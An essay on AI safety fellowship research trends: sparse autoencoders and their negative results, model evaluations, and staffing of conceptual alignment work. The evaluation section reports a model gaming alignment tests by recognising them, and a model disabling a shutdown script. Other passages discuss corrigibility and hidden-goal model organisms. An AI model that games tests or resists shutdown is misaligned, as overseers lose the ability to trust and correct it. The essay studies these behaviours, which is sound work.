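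The only evidence of a trend in theory's share is indirect. In the discussion of their retrospective, Rocket and colleagues described winter 2023–24 as the cohort most dominated by empirical research up to then. That suggests a smaller share for theory than in earlier cohorts, whose mentors included researchers from MIRI, an institute known for mathematical work on alignment. But there is no figure for theory in any cohort from 2023 to 2025, so we can't tell how large the fall was or whether it lasted. Theory's 10 per cent of streams for winter 2027 could be a recovery, a further decline or no change.

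These shares don't separate SAEs from the rest of interpretability. The summer 2023 interpretability papers also covered how models represent sentiment and how they compensate when researchers disable one of their components. SAEs could therefore have become a favourite topic for newcomers in 2024 even if interpretability's overall share stayed level or fell. To check, someone would have to apply the same labels to every cohort's projects, based on their titles and abstracts, ideally recording both a main area and any others. Project titles would also let them separate evals of dangerous capabilities from other tests of models, which the summer 2023 figure combines.

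## Why did sparse autoencoders and model evaluations suit short fellowships?

Newcomers to either kind of project could start with public models and free software, and soon have a number to compare with other people's. The usual metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) turned out to be a poor guide to whether the method was useful. By March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and fellows at MATS had found that much simpler methods did better on practical tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made basic SAE research a lower priority. Evaluation work has lasted better, partly because governments and non-profits need people to do it as well as labs, but the scores are often hard to interpret.

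### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers want to identify which concepts the model is using, but a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, and letting the directions overlap.

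An SAE tries to find those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained some of the first SAEs for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their SAE works as follows:

1. It calculates a score for each of a large number of features. With twice as many features as numbers in the vector, a vector of 512 numbers gives 1,024 scores.
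2. It adds an adjustable offset to each score and replaces negative results with zero, so that only a few features stay active.
3. It multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's score and adds the results together, which gives a rebuilt version of the original vector.
4. During training, it incurs a penalty for errors in the rebuilt vector and another for the total activity of its features. The training process adjusts the directions and offsets to reduce the sum of the two.

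In symbols, the SAE computes

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

and training minimises the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

- *x* is the activation vector and *x̂* is the rebuilt version.
- *M* is a table with one row for each feature. Each row is that feature's direction, scaled to length 1. *M*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
- *b* is the list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.
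- *c* is the list of feature activities.
- ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the rebuilding error: the differences between the two vectors, squared and added up.
- ‖*c*‖₁ is the sum of the feature activities.
- *α* sets how much activity counts compared with error.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector perfectly with 3 of A and 4 of B, for a total activity of 7, or with 5 of C alone. If *α* is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the solution with one active feature.

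Training would settle on 4.95 of C instead of 5, because the reduction in activity outweighs the tiny error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 SAE studies, describes this shrinkage as a side effect of penalising total activity. Later designs control the number of active features in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the most active features and drops the rest.

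The features have no names after training, so Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of text in which a feature was active and asked it to describe what they had in common. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The feature's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one it described as responding to legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. On average, SAE features scored higher than directions from older methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

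### What made SAEs a three-month project

Cunningham, who listed MATS as an affiliation, and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Larger models did not require much hardware either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, used models with roughly 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, comparing three designs at five levels of sparsity means training 15 SAEs, which one processor could finish in about 180 hours, or just over a week.

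Many projects could skip this step from August 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. SAELens, a shared software library, lets researchers train SAEs or load finished ones with a few lines of code, as the instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* show. Anyone can look up a feature on the website Neuronpedia and see which texts activate it.

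The field also had simple measures of progress. Researchers could plot how accurately an SAE rebuilt activation vectors against how many features it used. A design that was more accurate with the same number of active features was publishable, and an outsider could easily see the improvement.

Mentors at labs wanted the results. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Neel Nanda, who led the team, was also one of MATS's most prolific mentors. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. That is one person's impression, but it fits how fellowships assign projects.

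### One fellowship project from question to result

A team of four at LASR Labs asked whether an SAE feature that seems to detect something does so reliably. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised them, according to the team's summary of *A is for Absorption*. Decode Research builds interpretability tools, and one of its founders had been a MATS fellow in summer 2024.

For *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues chose a property with an indisputable right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked it about a new word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activation vectors separates words beginning with that letter from other words. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched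 each probe. No Gemma Scope SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

One feature looked like a good detector of words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed words and false detections, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it was inactive on the word "short". A different feature, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

The team switched off that second feature and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct letter. The preference fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. They then removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature and repeated the test. Switching off the feature no longer had much effect, so the "short" feature had been supplying the information about the first letter. The team called this problem "feature absorption".

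Absorption happens for the same reason that one feature had a lower activity penalty than two in the (3, 4) example. A person would like to see two active features for "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. An SAE can lower its penalty by rebuilding the same vector with a single feature that combines them. The team confirmed this explanation with four invented features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. The team also proved mathematically that absorption reduces the loss in that case.

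Finally, they devised a way to measure how often absorption happened and applied it to hundreds of SAEs. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other small models. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Their measure worked only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B and probably missed some cases. Still, the results gave reason to worry that a "deception" feature used as an alarm might stay inactive when a model was being deceptive.

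This was an unusually good project for a newcomer. The model and most of the SAEs were free, a computer could mark the answers, and a single word was enough to explain the problem. It was also useful to other researchers. Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposed a new design partly to reduce absorption, and Google DeepMind later adopted it for its own tools. Chanin and colleagues gave a talk on their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025.

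### The negative results of 2025

To find out whether SAEs were useful despite their flaws, researchers had to compare them with simpler methods on tasks that people cared about for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison. They used activation vectors from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that the detectors had never seen, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

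The team had expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0, a perfect score, on the training examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

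Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed vectors. On unfamiliar requests, this probe's AUC was 0.048 lower than that of the probe trained on the original vectors, so the SAE had lost some information needed for the task.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The published results may therefore understate how useful the SAEs were.

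Fellows had reached a similar conclusion. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), working in Nanda's MATS stream, tested what SAEs would add to standard methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the best standard method using one set of examples and scored it on another. They then repeated the process with SAE-based detectors among the candidates. Adding the detectors brought no consistent improvement, even with few examples, mislabelled examples, very uneven classes or a change in the kind of text.

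*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the two fellows' promising results kept disappearing once they found a stronger baseline. At first, SAE detectors beat ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the fellows let the detectors use information from every word of a text instead of only the last, but the ordinary methods were still using only the last word. When the fellows gave those methods the whole text too, the SAE detectors won on only 8.7 per cent.

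One reader argued that even a perfect SAE might have failed this test, because the fellows used the same layer of the model for every task and the relevant concept might have been clear only in another layer. An ordinary classifier could still combine many weak clues, which an SAE detector limited to a few features could not do. Another commenter agreed that this could favour the ordinary methods somewhat, but doubted that the effect was large.

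The two negative studies were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the fellows' paper (Kantamneni and colleagues). But the overlap makes it harder to dismiss the results as the work of people who had always disliked SAEs. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on the method, and the fellows wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

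Smith and colleagues concluded that the field was probably over-invested in SAEs, though they did not think everyone should stop working on them. In December 2025, their team at Google DeepMind announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had previously hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but would now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable proxy task on current models, and try the simplest methods first. It encouraged researchers elsewhere to do the same.

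Looking back on 2024, the team thought it had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activation vectors, without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any particular purpose. In its first six months of SAE research, it had learned little about whether the method would do what the team wanted. The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising.

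Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs after its change of strategy. On 19 December 2025, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and related tools for all sizes of its Gemma 3 models. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. No fellowship could afford that, but fellows can use the results for free. SAE projects therefore became easier to start just as one of the main labs was losing interest in them.

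*the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the new strategy, warning that if interpretability must beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will keep whatever raises the score rather than what helps them understand the model. Google DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that a task can test understanding directly. For example, in one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it.

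### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results cover only one way of using SAEs. Detecting harmful intent and making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge both start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. For such tasks, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe, or just write a prompt. *Position* argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues presented the argument in 2026 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

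In one of their examples, a researcher can use an SAE to list thousands of concepts that occur in news headlines and then see which of them predict how many people click. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, but the researcher did not have to think of it first. Anthropic has used closely related tools to find out which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

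This account fits most of the evidence, including the stray question marks. But simpler methods can sometimes lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and Engels used SAEs to find several faults in datasets and later found the same faults with ordinary probes, although SAEs made the search considerably easier. The advantage of SAEs may therefore be convenience in some cases.

A later result from Korznikov and colleagues also complicates the argument. They trained SAEs after restricting some of their parts to random or nearly random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing a model's knowledge, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The standard tests therefore barely distinguish the two kinds, though this does not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

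The same researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Reconstruction accuracy, which had made SAE projects easy to judge, could therefore be high even when an SAE had missed most of the features it was meant to find.

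This matters less for the headlines than for the study of models. Researchers can test on new headlines whether surprise attracts readers, however the SAE came up with the idea. But if an SAE suggests that a model is planning a rhyme, somebody still has to show that the model uses that concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar line between a useful feature and a correct explanation of how the model works. They recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and using an SAE when a reusable list of detailed features would help with discovery or with many different questions.

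### Was the SAE wave a mistake?

SAEs were a reasonable bet in 2023 because they addressed a real obstacle to understanding models and produced better early results than the available alternatives. agarriga, who did not find SAEs helpful in their own research, still considers them the best attempt so far at separating the concepts a language model uses.

The mistake was to let so many people refine the method before testing whether it was useful. Linear probes were already available, so researchers could have made the main comparison much sooner. About 18 months passed between Cunningham and colleagues' paper and Google DeepMind's negative results. That is fairly quick for a scientific field, but long enough for three MATS cohorts to choose their projects. Interpretability was growing rapidly during roughly the same period. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin said the field had grown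 from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

Some people in the field began questioning the method before March 2025. Chanin and colleagues published their criticism in September 2024, and Nanda (2024) discussed how well the method worked and its biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders*, at a NeurIPS workshop that year. Others think the warning signs were visible much earlier. One longstanding sceptic, commenting on Google DeepMind's change of strategy, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the method's dominance.

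Many of the researchers who chose SAEs had the same mentors, used the same tools and looked at the same measures of progress, so their number was weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed. It could still reassure an outsider after the bad news. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the questioner estimated that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and thought it unlikely "that so many talented people went astray".

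Participants in MATS and LASR Labs produced two of the most influential criticisms of SAEs, with support from mentors who worked on SAEs themselves. We might have expected fellows to avoid such awkward findings if they had chosen SAEs only to impress employers. Their work was just as legible as a new SAE design would have been, so newcomers could build a reputation by criticising a popular method, although they still had to work on a popular topic to do so. It is much less certain that they would have received as much attention for a negative result in an area that few people followed.

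### What newcomers can evaluate with ordinary access

A researcher needs access to a model's weights to study its internal activity. But many evaluations only require sending prompts to a model and recording its answers, which anybody with an account can do. A fellow can therefore test some of the strongest public models without working at the companies that made them. The fellow has to write the tasks, run them and decide how to score the answers.

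WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge that a MATS fellow from summer 2023 worked on with many other authors, is an example of such a test, though it is larger than a typical fellowship project. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25 per cent right.

With 3,668 questions, chance has little effect on the overall score. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way. With 100 questions, it would be about 10 points, so the test couldn't detect a modest difference between two models.

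WMDP also helps researchers judge methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. A successful method should bring the WMDP score down towards 25 per cent without reducing scores on tests of harmless knowledge, whereas a method that simply damaged the model would lower both. Even after a successful removal, the knowledge might be easy to restore, so Lamsiyah and colleagues say that a fair comparison of methods should include attempts to make the model relearn it.

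Readers can quickly check whether the researchers ran the test properly by inspecting the questions, running them on another model and recalculating the scores. It is harder to judge whether the researchers chose the right test, because the scores alone don't show how much a model would help someone trying to build a weapon. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than giving correct instructions, and even correct instructions may not be enough for a person without laboratory skills. A model might also fail a question because of its wording and still be able to help.

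### Who wanted people with evaluation skills

An evaluation project resembles the everyday work of several employers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. The non-profit METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for scheming. Frontier labs also test their own models before release.

MATS's interviews with employers and LASR Labs' list of alumni jobs suggest that evaluation skills helped some fellows find work at labs, but neither source shows how many evaluation jobs existed or how many people applied for each.

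Evaluation skills are a safer choice for newcomers than specialising in SAEs, because a range of employers hire for evaluations and newcomers can apply elsewhere if one lab changes its priorities. The two sets of skills also overlap. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research had compared SAE-based detectors of deceptive behaviour with linear probes, and that the probes did better there too.

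### Criticisms of evaluation projects

Models can recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model having become much better at noticing tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. That figure may still be an underestimate, because the method only partly removed the awareness.

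Google DeepMind's team saw this as a success for interpretability, since researchers had repaired a broken evaluation. It was also a warning to newcomers, because a fellow testing the model through an ordinary account could not change its internal activity, as Anthropic could, and might have reported a perfect score without discovering what was wrong with it. One solution is to develop the test on an open model first, although a weaker open model may not distinguish the test from ordinary use.

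An alarming result can also mislead. Google DeepMind's team investigated a test in which a model solved maths problems in a command-line environment. The model learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, but it could disable the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

This looked like an AI trying to preserve itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to try more complicated methods if necessary, but these two steps were enough.

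A fellow could have run the same check with ordinary access, and a reader could repeat it. The case therefore supports improving evaluations rather than abandoning them. But a fellow who stopped at the first result would have had a more exciting paper. Mentors and reviewers can counter the temptation to stop there by asking what else might explain the behaviour and treating a well-supported innocent explanation as a good result.

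One commenter on Google DeepMind's strategy objected that most of the AI safety field was trying to write persuasive memos for politicians instead of solving alignment. This objection could apply to evaluations meant mainly to show that a model is dangerous, because they do not explain how to build a safer one. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

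Evaluations can help with that progress when someone acts on the results. A lab might delay a release or fix a faulty safeguard, and researchers can use a benchmark such as WMDP to compare possible remedies. A fellow can make such action more likely by finding out, before writing the test, who would use the score and what result would change their decision.

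## Were conceptual questions short of researchers in 2023 to 2025?

Probably only a few dozen people worked full-time on conceptual questions about alignment in 2023 to 2025, while several hundred did empirical safety research. Few organisations offered jobs for conceptual work, and the number of jobs fell in 2024 when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of goal-directed agents. It is much harder to say whether one more person would have done more good in conceptual work than in empirical work.

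People who call an area "understaffed" may mean that few people work in it, that it has few jobs, or that an extra person would achieve more there than elsewhere. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an area may have few researchers because it is unpromising, and an area with many vacancies may already have enough people. AI safety as a whole could also be short of people. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers and argues that alignment research as a whole was not on track. Even if that is right, it doesn't show in which area an extra researcher would have achieved the most.

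### Three conceptual questions

Ontology identification is the problem of recognising a concept inside a mind whose concepts differ from ours. An ontology is the set of things into which a mind divides the world. When Chanin and colleagues tested features for first letters, they could check the results because everyone agrees which words begin with S. Nobody could check results that way for a concept people don't have. An AI's closest equivalent to our concept of harm might also fit every example we label, but differ from ours in a situation nobody foresaw. Some theorists study whether very different minds tend to learn similar concepts because the world itself makes some ways of summarising it more useful. If minds do, translating between them may be manageable.

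Another question is why an AI with a goal would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI scores 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first. It can then raise its expected score by disabling the switch. If it also scores 10 for being switched off, it has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. If it scores 11, it will try to get itself switched off. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual survey of research agendas, lists several attempts to avoid this problem, including one that uses agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank every pair of outcomes.

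The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a question closer to experiments, which is how likely a model is to do something so rare that tests will probably miss it. If a model would sabotage one request in a billion, a million random tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that would let researchers estimate such a probability without having seen an example. It can check its methods on events just common enough to measure.

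As this last case shows, conceptual research has no sharp boundary. The number of conceptual researchers changes considerably depending on whether you count people who use theory to plan experiments.

### How many people worked on them

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time staff of each known technical safety organisation. Its total for 2025 is 604 people, about twice its author's estimate for 2022. The table starts with the most clearly conceptual groups and ends with those that some people would leave out.

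| Group | Category in the analysis | Staff in 2025 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail Research | Agent foundations | 5 | 5 |
| CORAL | Agent foundations | 2 | 7 |
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 1 | 8 |
| ARC | Theoretical research | 4 | 12 |
| PIBBSS | Interdisciplinary | 5 | 17 |
| ACS | Interdisciplinary | 5 | 22 |
| Timaeus | Interpretability | 8 | 30 |

The three agent foundations groups had 1.3 per cent of the 604 people. The share rises to 2 per cent with ARC and 5 per cent with everyone in the table. The table lists Timaeus last because it runs many experiments, though it bases them on a mathematical theory of how structure forms in a network during training. PIBBSS also runs fellowships, so not all its staff are researchers. For comparison, three organisations that specialise in evals (METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute) had about 100 people between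 them.

These figures are rough, intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The analysis puts each organisation in a single category, so a theorist at Google DeepMind is counted only in the lab's total of 30. One reader noticed that estimates for earlier years had gone up whenever the author revised them, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. Another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. If the counts are too low, conceptual research had an even smaller share of the field than the table suggests.

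But the analysis probably also misses many conceptual researchers, because it includes very few people who work alone. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS that spring, describes how hard these people are to count. Some held positions at several organisations, so a count could include them more than once. Contractors could be missing altogether, as the writer was.

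The 2024 review counts people by research agenda instead of by employer. For many agendas it gives only a range, such as 1 to 10. Its 11 theory agendas on agency, corrigibility, concepts and related topics add up to between 14 and 86 people. Including three more agendas, on cooperation and on reflecting many people's values, raises the total to between 35 and 196. The true figure is unlikely to be near the top of that range, since that would require every agenda to be near its maximum. Some people also appear twice, such as John Wentworth, who is listed under both corrigibility and the study of shared concepts.

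Both sources therefore indicate that few people did this work, but not whether there were 20 or 80. Neither shows a reliable trend. The 2025 analysis applies each organisation's latest headcount to every year since its founding, so its growth curve is weak evidence of how many theorists there were in 2023.

Publications give a less lopsided picture. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 69 papers under five kinds of evals and 65 under nine theory agendas. The full total for evals was higher because the review had other evals agendas too. These counts also give a short theoretical essay the same weight as a benchmark that took a large team months to build. The review's compilers acknowledge that they mostly capture legible work on legible problems, so they may have missed early conceptual work that nobody had written up.

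### The jobs that disappeared

MIRI had been the main organization for agent foundations research. According to its 2024 strategy update, it began to focus on this research in 2013, and from 2017 to 2020 it prioritized new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving towards public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

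In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI explained that it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a long time. It therefore made public communication and policy its top priority, though at that point it still planned to support some technical research.

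A few months later, MIRI closed its agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), abramdemski, a researcher on the team, wrote in August that they had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Discussions about the team's future, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of their research time that year. The 2025 analysis puts the team at ten people. The other agent foundations groups on its list had eight between them, so by this estimate the closure removed more than half of the jobs in the area.

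The decision doesn't show that the team's research had been poor. Commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal opinion that the team had clearly been worthwhile at the time and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. MIRI could have agreed with all of this and still thought in 2024 that new theory would arrive too late.

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had long employed philosophers and other researchers on the risks from advanced AI, also closed in the same year. It had about ten technical safety staff by the same analysis, although not all of them did conceptual work. METR began as ARC's evals team and became independent in 2023. By 2025 it had about 31 people, while ARC, which had kept the theoretical work, had about four.

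Some agendas continued but changed their methods. Shard theory, which models an AI as driven by competing influences instead of a single goal, began largely as arguments about how values form. By 2024, the annual review described it as more of an empirical machine-learning agenda. Someone who made this change might have kept the same job and interests but would no longer have counted as a conceptual researcher.

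### Money and the labs' incentives

The 2024 review also records publicly announced funding for 2023–24, which totals about $3.8 million for its theory agendas. ARC received $1.7 million of this, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict involving AI systems, received $1.3 million. Redwood Research, whose control agenda had nine people, received $6.4 million, more than all the theory agendas combined.

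Three people worked on the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to define mathematically what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Its announced funding was $123,000. Two people trying to formalise ideas such as agency had $60,000. These sums would hardly support full-time researchers for two years, so these people may have had other income that the review did not find. Eight of the 14 theory agendas have no funding figure.

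The total also depends on what counts as theory. Researchers on "guaranteed safe AI" want an AI to prove mathematically that its proposed actions are safe before anyone carries them out. This agenda had more than $10 million, partly from the UK government, but the review classifies it as control research. Counting it as theory would more than triple the funding for theory. So funders were willing to spend heavily on mathematical work, at least when it aimed at a specific system that engineers might build.

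Frontier labs had little reason to make up for the lack of funding elsewhere. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified three areas in which companies had published few or no papers and probably wouldn't gain much more incentive to publish. Two of them, multi-agent safety and safety by design, include many conceptual questions. The third, model organisms, involves deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior, so labs were neglecting some experimental work too.

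Yet researchers quickly took up a topic close to the model organisms gap. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave much more generally, which they called emergent misalignment. By the end of the year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on the topic and listed 17 papers and posts. By comparison, the learning-theoretic agenda grew from about two people to three between 2023 and 2024. A surprising experiment that others can repeat with few resources gives newcomers an obvious next step, which a difficult mathematical programme rarely does.

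### The argument over where newcomers should go

MATS's 2024 study of what employers wanted, by yams and colleagues, led to a long argument about whether the field was training the right people. The study found much more demand for Iterators than for Connectors. A footnote defined technical AI safety as research that mainly studies current technology. One critic objected that theoretical mathematics is technical too, and that the study treated the people existing organisations wanted to hire as the people the problem required.

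The critic wanted newcomers to know that research on current models was "inevitably streetlighting". Such research was easier to make progress on, gave better feedback and had more money and people, but in the critic's opinion it avoided the central difficulties. The critic thought people might be able to show what any solution to alignment would have to do without knowing how to solve it, and then see that a whole body of research isn't trying to do that.

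Bloom, a former MATS fellow who worked on SAEs and now leads an interpretability team at the UK AI Security Institute, partly agreed. He thought that interpretability researchers could work on problems closer to the hard part of alignment, such as ontology identification. But he also thought that many people in the more legible areas didn't understand the alignment problem well enough to notice when they were choosing problems because they were easy to work on rather than important.

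The critic replied that existing experiments on ontology identification were nearly useless because they looked for concepts researchers could already recognise and did not deal with a mind that reorganises its concepts as it learns. Another commenter thought this was too pessimistic. They said that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide worked on interpretability professionally, so perhaps nobody had yet seriously attempted the harder experiments. In that case, the lack of results would be weak evidence that experiments could not help.

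The same commenter doubted that anybody could identify the hard part in advance, comparing this to planning the most difficult stretch of a climb before reaching base camp. The commenter thought the most useful research would probably start when somebody tried something simple, got an unexpected result and investigated it. In this view, work that seemed unrelated to a full solution could still be a step towards one.

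The critic and the other commenter disagreed most about whether today's language models are similar enough to future AI. The critic did not think language models were minds in the relevant sense, but agreed that experiments on them would be much more relevant if they were. The two also disagreed about how a theorist could discover a mistake. The critic recommended studying human thought through introspection, philosophy and mathematics, because humans are the only minds available. The other commenter considered introspection highly unreliable.

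They found one kind of experiment that interested them both, although the critic still preferred theory. The AI in the experiment would have learned to gamble well and to predict simple physical systems, but would have no explicit concept of probability. A researcher who saw only parts of its internal activity would try to predict whether it was about to form one. This would test whether researchers can use interpretability to follow a change in a mind's concepts, not just to find existing ones. However, the researcher would have the advantage of already understanding probability.

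Later work on SAEs gives each side some support. A few months after the exchange, Bloom supervised the LASR Labs project that discovered feature absorption. The team tested, in a small and measurable case, whether a feature matches the human concept it seems to match, and found a failure that few people would have predicted by argument alone. This fits Bloom's view that interpretability can get closer to the difficult questions. But the team had to choose a concept as simple as a word's first letter, and others had spent a year improving SAE scores, which was much what the critic had feared.

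### The defence of training more Iterators

MATS replied that its study described the jobs and funding that existed, not those that ought to exist. It changed the title and amended the footnote to say that there were few opportunities to do theoretical research not based on current methods. It had supported several theoretical agendas and wanted to support more, but agent foundations seemed particularly short of good mentors.

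In a separate discussion of the study, a reader argued that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they had probably made most of the easy discoveries, so each additional Iterator would achieve less. yams thought the field was nowhere near that point, and that each agenda could probably use more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. yams compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, when even second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, according to a remark attributed to Paul Dirac.

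yams did not want to stop training Connectors. The advice was to give priority to Iterators and Amplifiers for at least the next few months, then look again at what was missing. A mixed team of five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would, in yams's opinion, achieve more than 30 Iterators. This is a more moderate position than the demand for Iterators alone would suggest, and it implies that the field needs roughly one Connector for every five Iterators, a far higher proportion than the headcounts show for conceptual researchers. The comparison is loose, though, because most Connectors also run experiments.

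Others have made the empirical case more strongly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the supervision of superhuman AI "an ML problem, one we can do real science on" as models improve. If so, empirical researchers get better material with each new generation of models, while theorists who start early may have to guess what those models will be like. In December 2025, Google DeepMind went further and advised choosing problems with a measurable test on current models, which would rule out much agent foundations research, at least until somebody found a suitable test.

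MIRI's change of strategy also complicates the case for conceptual work. Someone can believe that empirical research misses the hard part of alignment and still not want newcomers to become theorists, because there may be too little time for theory to succeed. For someone who accepts MIRI's reasoning, policy work might be the best alternative to an evals project.

### When one more person does more good

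An invented example shows why the number of people already in an area matters. Suppose 300 people do empirical research and 20 do conceptual research, and that the value of each area grows with the logarithm of its headcount:

value = *w* × ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *w* is the area's weight, which combines how important its questions are with how likely research is to answer them. With a logarithm, every doubling of *n* adds the same amount, so going from 20 people to 40 helps an area as much as going from 300 to 600.

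One more person adds about *w*/*n*. If we set the weight of empirical work at 1, an extra empirical researcher adds 1/300 and an extra conceptual researcher adds *w*/20. The conceptual researcher does more good if

*w*/20 > 1/300, or *w* > 1/15

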